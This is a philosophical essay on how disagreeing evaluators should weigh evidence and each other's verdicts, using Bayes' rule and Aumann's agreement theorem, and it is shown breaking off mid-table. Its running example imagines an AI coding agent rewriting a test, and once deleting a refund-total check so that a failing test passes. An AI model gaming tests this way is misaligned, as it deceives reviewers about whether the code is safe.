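# Whether Disagreeing Evaluators Should Defer to the Evidence or to Each Other's Judgement of It

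## What it means to defer to evidence or to another evaluator

The epistemology of disagreement studies how people should respond on learning that someone else has reached a different conclusion. Croce's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* describes it as a recent branch of social epistemology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) dates sustained work on it to the twenty-first century. Most of that work concerns a narrow case in which two people disagree despite having the same evidence and equally good records of reading evidence of that kind. Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* gives the examples of jurors who have sat through the same trial and weather forecasters with the same meteorological data. Each of them can go back to the evidence, and can also take the other's conclusion as a sign that she has misread it.

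### Two reviewers and a code change

An AI agent has written a change to a company's payment software. Two reviewers, Ruth and Owen, read the code, the log of the automated tests and the company's requirements for merging a change into the main codebase. Ruth ends up 80% confident that the change is safe to merge, and Owen ends up 20% confident. When they compare notes, neither can point to anything the other failed to read.

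Ruth now has several options. She can leave her figure unchanged. She can reread the code and the log, looking for what led Owen to his. She can move some way towards his figure without rereading anything. Or she can hand the decision to Owen, a third reviewer or the manager who runs the release. She can also combine some of these, for example by rereading first and moving towards Owen's figure only if she finds nothing.

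She cannot leave the matter open without consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement distinguishes disagreements about what to believe from disagreements about what to do. A doctor who finds the cases for surgery and medication evenly balanced can suspend judgement about which is better, but the patient goes without surgery in the meantime. Similarly, the change stays unmerged while Ruth and Owen argue.

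Disputes like theirs are common enough to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects (the people who decide which changes go in) to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each one. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed an automated test suite, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but passing the tests still left room for disagreement about whether a change should be accepted.

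To estimate the noise, METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68%. Not every rejection was a new judgement of the same evidence, because the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and the issues were old. They also rated around 85% of these changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so the accept-or-reject decisions overstate some of the disagreements.

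An evaluator is any person or system that reads evidence and gives a verdict on a question. In code review, the evaluator is often an AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written changes in the same code repositories. It reports that, among agent-written changes with any recorded review, 57.63% were reviewed only by AI, 34.29% by both humans and AI, and 8.08% only by humans.

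### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

A verdict can be a yes or no, or it can be a number. Philosophers call a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 a credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. Kelly points out that we need numbers to describe compromise. If one person believes a claim and another disbelieves it, they can meet at suspended judgement. But if one disbelieves it and the other has suspended judgement, the terms "belief", "disbelief" and "suspended judgement" can't describe the halfway point. If their credences are 0.1 and 0.5, the halfway point is 0.3.

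The standard account of how credences should change with evidence rests on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose the test log shows every test passing, but the agent itself rewrote one of them. Ruth takes this for diligence, since the old test checked behaviour that the change was meant to alter. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe changes of this general kind, she would expect a log like this from 40 of the safe ones and 10 of the unsafe ones. Of the 50 changes with such a log, 40 are safe, so the probability that the change is safe, given the log, is 0.8.

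The same sum is quicker in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 makes odds of 1, and 0.8 makes odds of 4. To turn odds back into a probability, one divides them by one plus themselves. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, state Bayes' rule in this form:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Ruth's prior odds are 1 and her Bayes factor is 0.40/0.10 = 4, so her posterior odds are 1 × 4 = 4. This gives the claim a probability of 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8.

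Owen suspects that the agent weakened the test to pass it. He would expect such a log from 10 in 100 safe changes and 40 in 100 unsafe ones. His Bayes factor is 1/4, his posterior odds are 1/4, and his credence is 0.2. Both did the arithmetic correctly. They disagree about how often safe and unsafe changes leave a log like this one, which are inputs to Bayes' rule.

Ruth and Owen could have reached the same odds another way. Suppose they agreed that the log doubles the odds of safety, but Ruth was initially trusting of AI-written code (prior odds of 2) and Owen was distrustful (prior odds of 1/8). They would again finish at odds of 4 and 1/4. It is hard to say how much real reviewers differ in their initial trust. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), on the review of AI-written code, finds that earlier studies offer little insight into how individual reviewers differ in that trust and in the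 evidence they require.

Bayesians disagree about whether such a difference in starting points means that anyone is at fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior credences, so Ruth and Owen could both be rational at 0.8 and 0.2. Anyone who accepts uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational credence in a claim, must conclude that at least one of them is not rational.

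### Who counts as a peer

How much Owen's verdict should matter to Ruth depends on how well she thinks he reads evidence. A peer is an evaluator who has the same evidence and whom one judges equally likely to read it correctly. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) makes the second condition more exact. Ruth counts Owen as a peer if, before working through the question, she thinks that each of them would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed about it.

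The "if" in that test matters because a person can consider someone her equal in general accuracy but not in the event of a disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement describes someone who is very confident that global warming is happening and who thinks an acquaintance, Taylor, is as likely as she is to judge the question correctly. She therefore expects Taylor to agree. But if Taylor turned out to deny it, she would think it more than 95% likely that Taylor was wrong.

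The entry contrasts this with two students, Janice and Danny, who have often come up with different answers to the same mathematics problem. When they did, each was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the remaining 20%. Danny has every reason to expect the same odds in their next disagreement. Ruth and Owen resemble the students because they have disagreed about many changes before, and later events have shown each to be right about equally often.

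Ruth and Owen can be peers even if Ruth knows the payment code better and Owen has spent longer on the log, because the two advantages may offset each other. Exact equality is rare, as Croce notes, and people often know too little about one another to tell who is better placed to judge. Croce thinks it reasonable to treat those cases like disagreements between peers, because someone with no reason to rank the other person above or below herself faces the same difficulty.

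### Evidence about the change and evidence about its readers

The code, the log and the policy are first-order evidence, meaning evidence that bears directly on the question, which here is whether the change is safe. When Ruth hears Owen's 0.2, she learns that a competent reader of the same material reached a very different view. This gives her some reason to doubt her own reading, but no new information about the code. Evidence about whether someone has read the first-order evidence correctly is called higher-order evidence.

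Higher-order evidence need not come from another person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* introduces the idea with a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where thin air can impair a pilot's reasoning without the pilot noticing, and where pilots get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but it matters a good deal to whether she should trust her calculation. This evidence applies to her in particular, because someone checking the same figures from the ground would have no reason to worry about thin air.

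The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on higher-order evidence adds that an uncontroversial definition is hard to find. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes at least two uses of the term. It can mean evidence about whether a way of responding to evidence is reliable, as with Aisha's altitude, or evidence about which opinions a body of evidence makes rational. Owen's verdict can be either kind of evidence for Ruth, since it may suggest that she was careless this afternoon or that a rewritten test is a worse sign than she took it to be.

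### The reviewer and the overseer

The release manager has read neither the code nor the log and has only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.2. An overseer is someone who, like the release manager, must act on evaluators' verdicts and may not have read the evidence. The overseer and the reviewers face the same disagreement with different information, so the right answer for one may be wrong for the other.

Elga gives a precise meaning to complete deference. A person treats an advisor as an expert on some subject if, on learning that the advisor's credence in a claim is x, the person's own credence becomes x as well. In symbols, where P stands for the person's credences and P′ for the advisor's:

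P(claim | advisor has P′) = P′(claim)

Most people more or less defer to a weather forecaster because she has more information than they do and is better at drawing conclusions from it. Either reason can hold without the other. Someone who has been secretly seeding the clouds knows something the forecaster does not, and should ask what she would forecast if she knew it too. A drunk forecaster may have all the data and still not deserve to be followed.

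If Ruth had been the only reviewer, the overseer could have deferred to her completely and adopted her credence of 0.8. But the two reviewers disagree, so the overseer cannot match both. Kelly considers a third party in this position, whose only relevant evidence is that one of two equally well-informed people has a credence of 0.8 and the other 0.2. He writes that 0.5 is at least as reasonable as any other credence for that person.

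Bayes' rule gives the same result. If the overseer starts at even odds, treats the reviewers as interchangeable, and thinks them equally prone to err towards "safe" and towards "unsafe", then the pair of verdicts is equally probable whether the change is safe or unsafe. Its Bayes factor is 1, so the odds stay even. Kelly's proviso about other evidence matters here. An overseer who knew that nine in ten comparable changes had proved safe, and that neither reviewer had considered this, would start at odds of 9 to 1 that the change is safe. With a Bayes factor of 1, the overseer would stay at those odds, which equal a credence of 0.9.

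Unlike the overseer, Ruth and Owen can still consult the log when judging how likely the change is to be safe. Philosophers dispute whether this makes 0.5 the wrong answer for them. Suppose that the evidence makes safety unlikely, that Owen's 0.2 is the correct response to it, and that Ruth has overrated the passing tests. Kelly objects that if both reviewers now settle on 0.5, their answer depends entirely on their two original numbers and not at all on the log. Elga holds that Owen, even when he is right, learns nothing about who read the evidence better merely by comparing his verdict with Ruth's. Part of the dispute is about screening off, that is, whether someone who already has either the evidence or the verdicts can learn anything more from the other.

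Three positions have shaped the debate. On the Equal Weight View, a peer's verdict should count as much as one's own, so Ruth and Owen should both move to 0.5. On the Right Reasons View, an evaluator who read the evidence correctly may keep their verdict when a peer disagrees, so if the evidence supports 0.2, Owen may stay at 0.2 and Ruth should move there. On the Total Evidence View, the revised credence depends on both the original evidence and the verdicts, which in the same case would ordinarily put both reviewers between 0.2 and 0.5.

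An overseer can calculate the Equal Weight figure from the two numbers alone. The overseer can find the figure that either of the other views recommends only by reading the log or relying on someone who has, and the two people who have read it disagree.

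## Finding out whether two evaluators really have the same evidence

The three views all concern people who have the same evidence, so Ruth and Owen should first find out whether they do. Both have read the same file, but each also knows things that are not in it. Suppose Owen remembers that two months ago the same agent got a failing test to pass by deleting the line that checked refund totals. Ruth was on leave and never heard about it. Owen's memory is evidence about the new change, so he and Ruth do not have the same evidence until he tells her about it.

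In a case like this, Ruth does not have to decide how far to trust Owen's judgement, because he can tell her what he knows. In *Disagreement in a Group*, Eder borrows a starker example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. Two detectives are working on the same crime. One has evidence against a suspect called Lefty, the other against a suspect called Righty, and each justifiably believes their own suspect is guilty. When they learn of each other's conclusions, neither has any reason to suspect a mistake in reasoning, but they do have a reason to share their evidence.

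### Four sources of disagreement

Two verdicts can differ because the evaluators have different evidence, different starting assumptions or different standards, or because one of them has misread the evidence. An evaluator's starting assumptions are her prior odds. Her standards determine how much a given piece of evidence counts. Eder has a similar notion, "reasoning commitments", which she compares to a rule leading from evidence to a credence. On her account, a rational person's credences depend on both evidence and commitments, so two people can differ in either. A misreading is a mistake by the evaluator's own standards, as when Ruth takes a skipped test for a passed one.

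When verdicts are yes or no, standards also include how confident a reviewer must be before approving. Two reviewers who are both 80% confident will give opposite verdicts if one requires 75% to approve and the other requires 95%.

Ruth and Owen can find out which of these divides them by asking each other questions. To check for different evidence, each lists everything they based their verdict on, including memories of the agent's earlier work. If Ruth hears about the refund test and drops to 0.3, missing evidence accounted for most of the gap. To check starting assumptions, each says what figure they would have given before opening the log. In the version where they agree that the log doubles the odds of safety, Ruth would answer 67% and Owen 11%.

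To check whether they judge evidence by the same standards, Ruth and Owen each look only at the log and estimate how many of 100 safe changes, and how many of 100 unsafe ones, would produce a log like it. In the other version of the story, Owen's two figures are Ruth's swapped. Reviewers who differ in this way will probably disagree in the same direction the next time an agent rewrites a test. If one of them has misread the log instead, Ruth and Owen can find the mistake by going through the file together. Owen points to the skipped test, and Ruth withdraws her figure, though she hasn't changed her mind about how much a skipped test matters.

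Evaluators can easily overlook differences in how much they trust a source. Henderson (2026), in *Polarization and Disagreement*, points out that two people who start with the same attitude to a claim, and differ only about how reliable their sources are, can still come to disagree after seeing the same evidence. Ruth and Owen should therefore ask how much each of them trusts the test suite, as well as how each reads its output.

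Some differences in assumptions and standards are questions of fact. If the company has kept records of changes in which an agent rewrote a test, Ruth and Owen can count how many of those changes proved safe and use that shared evidence instead of their separate guesses.

### The agreement theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start from the same prior, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, then those credences must be equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people can make their credences common knowledge by telling them to each other, provided they trust each other.

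The theorem needs strong assumptions. A prior here assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, not just to one claim. Each state includes the evidence each person would receive, so the prior covers standards as well as starting assumptions. Both people must revise their credences by Bayes' rule. Each must also know what kinds of evidence the other might have received, but need not know which kind the other did receive.

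Aumann's paper contains a small example with four equally likely states, which we can picture as a face-down card numbered 1, 2, 3 or 4. The question is whether the card's number is in {1,4}. Ana knows whether the number is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and Ben knows only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of clue the other has. The card is a 1. Ana is left with 1 and 2, one of which makes the answer yes, so her credence in yes is 1/2. Ben is left with 1, 2 and 3, so his is 1/3.

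Each can already work out the other's credence. Ana knows the card is not a 4, so she knows that Ben's credence is 1/3. Ben knows that Ana's is 1/2, because either clue she could have received would give her that credence. But as far as Ben can tell, the card may be a 3. In that case Ana would not know whether it was a 3 or a 4, so she would not know whether Ben's credence was 1/3 or 1. Their credences are therefore not common knowledge, and they can differ without contradicting the theorem.

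Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how conversation closes the gap. If two people have a common prior and finitely many possible clues, and they keep announcing their credences and revising them, they will end with the same credence. Ana and Ben need four announcements:

| Turn | Announcement | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana: 1/2 | Nothing. Ana would have said 1/2 with either clue. |
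| 2 | Ben: 1/3 | The card is not a 4, or Ben would have said 1. Ana knew this already. |
| 3 | Ana: 1/2 | Ana's clue is {1,2}. With {3,4} she would now know that the card was a 3, and would have said 0. |
| 4 | Ben: 1/2 | Ben now knows that the card is a 1 or a 2, and they agree. |

By the end it is common knowledge that the card is a 1 or a 2, and both credences equal the probability of a yes given that fact. Aumann's proof generalises this. Let C be the most specific fact that is common knowledge between the two people. If Ana's credence q is also common knowledge, then every clue she could have had, consistently with C, would have led her to q. The probability of the claim given C is a weighted average of the credences those clues would produce, and an average of figures that all equal q is q. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so

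Ana's credence = P(claim | C) = Ben's credence

According to Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, the two people in such a conversation agree in fewer steps than the number of clues one could have had plus the number the other could have had. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that, for any number of steps, one can construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting credences until the last step and then agree. In the card example, Ben learned something from Ana only when she repeated herself.

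This makes it hard for an overseer to judge a dispute from a list of figures. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis later proved in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that any finite series of alternating credences could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people, unless someone announces 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately agree. A release manager who watches Ruth repeat 0.8 and Owen repeat 0.2 therefore cannot tell from the numbers alone that either of them is being stubborn.

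*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that approximate knowledge of each other's credences can be enough for approximate agreement, in conversations where each person gains that knowledge over time. But Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses without stating them in the theorem. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that both update only on truths. Lederman constructs cases in which weakening any one of these assumptions lets people with a common prior go on disagreeing, even though each knows the other's credence and both in fact reason correctly. The first assumption matters because if Ana does not know that Ben shares her prior, she cannot safely infer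 his clue from his credence.

### What people can lose by exchanging only verdicts

In the card example, Ana and Ben end up with the credence they would have reached by showing each other their clues. Announcing credences does not always achieve this. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, see only their own result, and are asked how likely it is that the coins match. Each says 1/2 whether their own coin shows heads or tails, because the other coin is equally likely to show either. So neither learns anything from the other's answer, and both keep saying 1/2 however many times they exchange answers. If either had said what their coin showed, the other would have known at once whether the coins match.

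The coins have the same structure as one of Liang's examples. The four states are the four pairs of results, and in each, both people assign a probability of 1/2. The theorem holds, since they agree. But they agree on the probability given what is common knowledge, which here is only the set-up, so their answer doesn't reflect their separate evidence. An overseer who hears two independent verdicts of 1/2 might reasonably conclude that the question is still open, even though the reviewers' combined evidence would settle it.

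Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. With probability 1, their process takes people in one step to the credence they would have reached by sharing their evidence. A small change to the coins shows why. Suppose the first coin lands heads 60% of the time and the second 70%, and both people know this. The person watching the first coin will say 0.7 if she sees heads and 0.3 if she sees tails. The other will say 0.6 or 0.4. Different evidence now leads to different figures, so each can work out the other's result from the figure announced.

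That depends on exact numbers and on knowing which evidence would produce which number. Ruth's "80%" is rounded, and she could have reached it in many ways. Even an exact credence may not indicate how much evidence someone has. Aumann imagines two people estimating the chance that a coin of unknown bias will land heads next time, who both start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Someone who has seen a single toss land heads should say 2/3, and so should someone who has seen three heads and one tail.

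The difference matters when they combine what they know. Suppose one person has seen one head and says 2/3, while the other has seen one head and three tails and says 1/3. The midpoint is 1/2, but together they have seen two heads in five tosses, for which the correct figure is 3/7, or about 0.43. If the first person had seen three heads and a tail, they would still have said 2/3, but the correct combined figure would have been 1/2. Aumann's result implies that, with his assumptions, repeated announcements would eventually bring their credences together, but they would agree much sooner if each said how many heads and tails they had seen. Ruth and Owen likewise do better to exchange their reasons than to keep repeating their percentages.

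### Disagreement when the evidence is fully shared

Suppose Ruth and Owen have done this, and each now knows everything relevant that the other knows. If they also had the same prior and followed Bayes' rule, they could not disagree, because both would calculate the probability of safety from the same prior and the same evidence. This argument does not need Aumann's theorem, so Lederman's objections do not apply to it. If they still disagree, at least one of them has misread the evidence, or they have different starting assumptions or standards.

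A misreading can come from a lasting bias. Aumann notes that people who respect each other's intelligence may still attribute systematic biases to each other, such as a tendency to disregard unwelcome information. A reviewer with such a bias will keep erring in the same direction, so she will seem to have different standards. To tell a bias from a difference in standards, her colleague may need to ask whether she would defend the pattern once she saw it.

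Differences in priors can last indefinitely. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) gives an example in which two people with different priors announce their estimates of an asset's value, learn nothing further from each other, and disagree forever. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that even a large amount of shared evidence need not bring reasonable people together, and can even drive them apart.

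In one of their examples, two people give different credences to some claim G, 0.1 and 0.9, but both regard a certain coin as fair and unrelated to G. The coin and the claim "match" if G is true and the coin lands heads, or if G is false and it lands tails. Both people give a match a probability of 0.5. They then watch the coin land heads. Now there is a match only if G is true, so one person's probability for a match falls to 0.1 and the other's rises to 0.9, even though they saw the same toss and neither made a mistake.

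Nielsen and Stewart also show exactly when evidence has this effect. It pushes two people further apart on a claim when the Bayes factor is below 1 for the person who starts with the lower credence and above 1 for the other. If they start with equal credences, it must be below 1 for one of them and above 1 for the other. Ruth and Owen meet this condition in the version of their story where they start with equal credences and disagree about the log, so the evidence they share divides them.

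More evidence may not help either. In 1962 Blackwell and Dubins proved that two people who share an ever-growing body of evidence, complete enough to settle every question eventually, can each be certain that their credences will converge, provided neither gives a positive probability to anything the other gives a probability of zero. Nielsen and Stewart see no reason why rational people must meet this condition. They show that if one person's prior meets it to degree 0.9, in a sense they define, she should give a probability of 0.9 to eventual consensus and 0.1 to ending up as far from the other person as possible. Code reviewers stop after a finite amount of evidence, so the coin example is closer to their situation, and it is enough to show that Ruth cannot infer from a lasting disagreement alone that Owen has reasoned badly.

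### Whether the same evidence can support two rational credences

Nielsen and Stewart's people obey the rules of probability, but they can all be rational only if more than one prior is rational. Uniqueness rules that out, while permissivism holds that some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational credence in the same claim.

*Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) sets out a well-known argument against permissivism by the philosopher Roger White. Imagine taking a pill that will give you a belief about some question, with an even chance that the belief is true. It would be odd to keep the belief after remembering where it came from. Now suppose you learn that some rational people conclude from a body of evidence that a claim is true, while others conclude that it is false. You then look at the evidence and come to believe the claim. White argues that you had no better chance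 of reaching the truth this way than by taking the pill. If so, permissivism undermines the beliefs it was supposed to permit.

Weatherson replies that the two cases are very different. Unlike someone who took the pill, the person who looks at the evidence has reasons for her belief, can defend it against objections, and knows what would make her give it up. Weatherson thinks the comparison works only if, once a person has formed a judgement, her evidence no longer counts separately from the fact that she formed it. He rejects that assumption.

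His reply shows that the belief formed on evidence is better supported, but White asked which of the two beliefs is more likely to be true. Suppose Ruth knew that equally good reviewers split evenly over logs of this kind. She could have excellent reasons for approving the change and still wonder whether she was on the right side. To answer White, a permissivist has to explain why the evidence in front of Ruth gives her a better than even chance of being right.

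White aims his argument at cases where one rational person believes a claim and another believes the opposite. Permissivism is easier to accept when their credences differ only slightly. Kelly imagines two people with the same evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other slightly lower. Both credences are reasonable, and each person recognised before they met that someone could reasonably hold the other's. Kelly sees no reason for either to change their credence on learning that such a person exists. The pill comparison is weaker here, because a pill that gave you a credence of either 0.7 or 0.69 would make little difference to your accuracy.

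Kelly uses the case to challenge the Equal Weight View, which requires both people to revise their credences. He thinks its defenders should deny that the case is possible, which commits them to uniqueness. They must then say that a person whose credence is off by a hundredth is less than fully rational. In Bayesian terms, there would have to be a single rational prior, and Kelly notes that even Bayesians who place extra restrictions on priors rarely claim this. He rejects uniqueness himself, but grants it for most of his argument against the Equal Weight View.

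Others have tried to refute uniqueness with Aumann's theorem. If uniqueness is true, rational people share a prior, so by the theorem they should never knowingly disagree. Yet scientists who have debated for decades, or jurors at the end of a long trial, seem to disagree knowingly and rationally. Lederman replies that the argument needs the further assumptions he identified, which a defender of uniqueness can reject. But this reply protects uniqueness only if the scientists or jurors still differ in some of their evidence, because people who apply the same prior to the same evidence reach the same conclusion.

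Neither side has a decisive argument. *Impermissive Bayesianism* reviews four common considerations, including intuitions about particular cases on both sides, and finds them largely inconclusive. A *new argument for uniqueness about evidential support*, published in 2023, argues that permissivists have concentrated on finding counterexamples to uniqueness and still need to explain when evidence permits more than one response and when it does not. Ruth would need that explanation to know whether 0.8 and 0.2 could both be reasonable, since the gap between them is far larger than the one in Kelly's example.

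If uniqueness is true, then once Ruth and Owen have confirmed that their evidence is the same, they know that at least one of them has made an error. It may be a misread line, a bad starting assumption or a misjudgement of what a rewritten test indicates, and it makes sense for both to look for it. If permissivism is true, there may be no error to find. They could reread the log and still disagree, and if each came to see the other's figure as reasonable, neither would have to revise their own. But permissivism does not mean that every figure is reasonable, so they would still have to check for a misreading before concluding that both of theirs are.

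The release manager must decide in either case. If uniqueness is true, there is a correct figure for the evidence, and the manager can ask for another attempt to find it. If both reviewers can be reasonable despite disagreeing, the manager must choose whose assumptions and standards the company will act on. Companies can make part of that choice in advance by stating how confident a reviewer must be to approve a payment change and what to assume when an agent has rewritten a test. Reviewers who then apply those rules to the same file and still disagree have much better reason to suspect a misreading.

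## Giving the other evaluator's verdict equal weight

Suppose Ruth and Owen have exchanged everything they know and gone through the file together, and neither has found a mistake. Ruth is still at 0.8 and Owen at 0.2. On the Equal Weight View, both should move to 0.5.

The philosophers Richard Feldman, David Christensen and Adam Elga have each defended a version of this view. Feldman states his version in terms of belief and disbelief. In a passage that Kelly quotes, he argues that when two equally careful people review the same information and reach contrary conclusions, neither point of view is "somehow privileged", and both people should suspend judgement.

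Elga's rule is that once you learn that an advisor disagrees with you, your confidence in your own answer should match your "prior conditional probability that you would be right". The probability is "prior" because you set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question and what you know of the advisor's, and "conditional" because you take into account whatever you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement.

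Ruth regards Owen as a peer, so before opening the log she would have given herself a 50% chance of being right if they disagreed. Under the rule, she should keep that estimate now that they have disagreed, which makes her credence that the change is safe 0.5.

How likely you are to be right in a disagreement can depend on the circumstances. Elga imagines a friend who cannot think straight in hot weather. If you expected to be right in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements with him, you should be 80% confident that you are right when one occurs. The rule therefore also covers advisors who are better or worse than you, and it requires equal weight only when you expected beforehand to be right 50% of the time.

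### Diners, horses and thermometers

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, supports the view with a restaurant bill. Five people agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times before and usually agreed, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and both feel as sure as usual. Christensen thinks it clear that the diner who got $43 should become less confident of it. He also thinks, though he finds this less obvious, that she should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

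Kelly rejects the Equal Weight View but describes two cases that make it attractive. In the first, two people with equally good eyesight stand side by side at the finish of a very close horse race. One sees Horse A win and the other sees Horse B win. Many people find it obvious that both should suspend judgement until they get more evidence. In the second, two people's thermometers, which have been equally reliable, read 68 and 72 degrees. Neither person can reasonably prefer a reading just because it came from their own thermometer. But the two readings are all the evidence these people have, whereas Ruth and Owen still have the log. Kelly's objections to the Equal Weight View start from that difference.

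Someone might also object that people are entitled to favour their own reasoning because they can follow it in a way that they cannot follow a thermometer's workings. Christensen replies with the example of two meteorologists who have equally good records and study the same data. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. If someone had asked them beforehand who would be more likely to have erred if they produced these figures, each should have said that both were equally likely. Each also knew that they would then have an apparently convincing argument for their own figure, so having one now gives them no new reason to favour it.

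Christensen also argues for moving all the way to the midpoint. Suppose two doctors examine a seriously ill patient whose symptoms have only two possible explanations, A and B. The first doctor gives A a probability of 65% and B 35%, and the second gives the reverse. The first doctor knows that her colleague is slightly more reliable. Christensen thinks she should treat the patient for B, and asks doubters to consider what they would want if they were the patient. Treating for B is reasonable only if she is more confident of B than of A, which requires moving more than halfway towards her colleague's view. If she should move slightly more than halfway towards a slightly more reliable colleague, there is little reason to deny that she should move halfway towards an equally reliable one.

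Christensen uses a similar case against permissivism. If the treatment for A were excruciatingly painful, a doctor who favoured A could hardly prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supported her colleague's figures just as well as hers. He finds uniqueness attractive but does not think the case for compromise depends on it. Even if a range of credences were reasonable, two figures as far apart as Ruth's and Owen's would be some evidence that at least one lay outside that range.

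### The independence requirement

Ruth could avoid compromise by arguing that the change is safe and Owen thinks it isn't, so he has made a mistake this time and she can ignore him. Anyone who holds a conciliatory view, on which a peer's disagreement should change your opinion at least a little, needs to explain what is wrong with this argument.

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, relies on a principle he calls Independence. When Ruth decides how far to trust Owen's verdict on the change, she must not rely on the reasoning behind her own verdict. She may consider his record, his training and how much sleep he has had, but not her conclusion that the rewritten test was harmless. Without a restriction like this, Christensen argues, a non-expert could dismiss any number of experts by saying that they had all reached the wrong answer.

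In an extreme version of the restaurant case, 17 diners who are expert at mental arithmetic agree on $45, while one diner of ordinary ability gets $43. Christensen thinks that diner would be grossly irrational to remain as confident as before, even if $43 were correct. This is a problem for the Right Reasons View, which in its simplest form allows the diner to stay that confident.

Elga argues for equal weight by considering many disagreements together. Two friends who regard each other as peers judge a long series of horse races and then compare their answers, without finding out which horses won. Suppose one of them, Ana, could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed. After 20 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 14. If she treated the races as independent, she would be about 95% confident of having been right in most of them, and after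 100 disagreements she would be more than 99.99% confident. She would then be almost certain that she was the better judge, just from comparing two lists of answers. Elga calls this absurd and concludes that Ana should not have been more than 50% confident of being right in any of the disagreements.

He adds that the result is just as absurd if Ana is the better judge, because the comparison gives her no evidence that she is. He likens her to someone who tests her colour vision by looking at a wall, seeing red, and counting that as a correct answer. Kelly disagrees, and thinks that someone who has read the shared evidence better than a peer is sometimes justified in rating the peer's performance lower as a result.

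Code reviewers are better off than Ana because they sometimes find out who was right. If a change that Ruth approved and Owen opposed later corrupts customers' refunds, that is evidence about both reviewers' judgement that doesn't depend on how either of them read the log. If Ruth suspects she is the better reviewer, she can look up how their past disagreements turned out.

### An answer larger than the whole bill

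Now suppose the friend announces that each share is $450, more than the whole table's bill. Hardly anyone thinks the $43 diner should take this seriously. If asked why, she would probably say that $450 can't be right because it exceeds the bill. But that is also her reason for rejecting the figure, so she seems to be judging her friend by the reasoning that Independence tells her to set aside.

Elga treats her reaction as one of the circumstances of the disagreement. Before doing the sum, she could have asked who would probably be right if they disagreed and her friend's answer struck her as insane. She would reasonably have picked herself, so under his rule she can now favour her own answer. If she also learns that her friend finds $43 insane, and each of them has been right equally often in past disputes of that kind, her confidence should return to 50% under the rule.

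Christensen explains that the diner can stand firm because she knows she used a more reliable method than her friend. Comparing a share with the total is much less prone to error than mental arithmetic. If the diner had reached $450 herself, she would have made this comparison and rejected the answer, and she has good reason to think that her friend did not make it.

Christensen doesn't think an evaluator's strong conviction is enough reason to give the other's verdict less weight. He imagines two people with the rare ability to "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime, both of them almost always right. If they disagree about a number, each should become less confident, however obvious their own answer looks.

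Independence is harder to defend when both diners are very careful. Each works out the sum on paper, checks it, and repeats it several times on a calculator. One gets $43 every time, and the other says he got $45 every time. Many people feel the first diner need not become much less confident. The philosophers Jennifer Lackey and Ernest Sosa take cases like this to show that Independence is false. Sosa says of a similar case that he has no independent reason to think less of his opponent: "Only based on our disagreement can I now demote him."

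Christensen answers that the diner does have an independent reason. Two people who check an easy sum this carefully almost never get different answers, so something strange has probably happened. One of them may be joking, lying, drunk or having a psychotic episode. She can rule out most of these for herself, but not for her friend. Christensen, following Lackey, calls what the diner knows about herself "personal information". Her reasoning doesn't rely on the $43 figure, and she could have gone through it before seeing the bill, so it does not violate Independence.

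Some invented numbers show why the same information matters so little when people do the sum once in their heads. Imagine 100,000 dinners of each kind and count the disagreements by cause, ignoring the rare cases in which both people go wrong:

| Cause of the disagreement | Sum done once in the head | Sum checked repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| The diner made an ordinary slip | 5,000 | 1 |
| Her friend made an ordinary slip | 5,000 | 1 |
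| Her friend was joking, lying or impaired | 100 | 100 |
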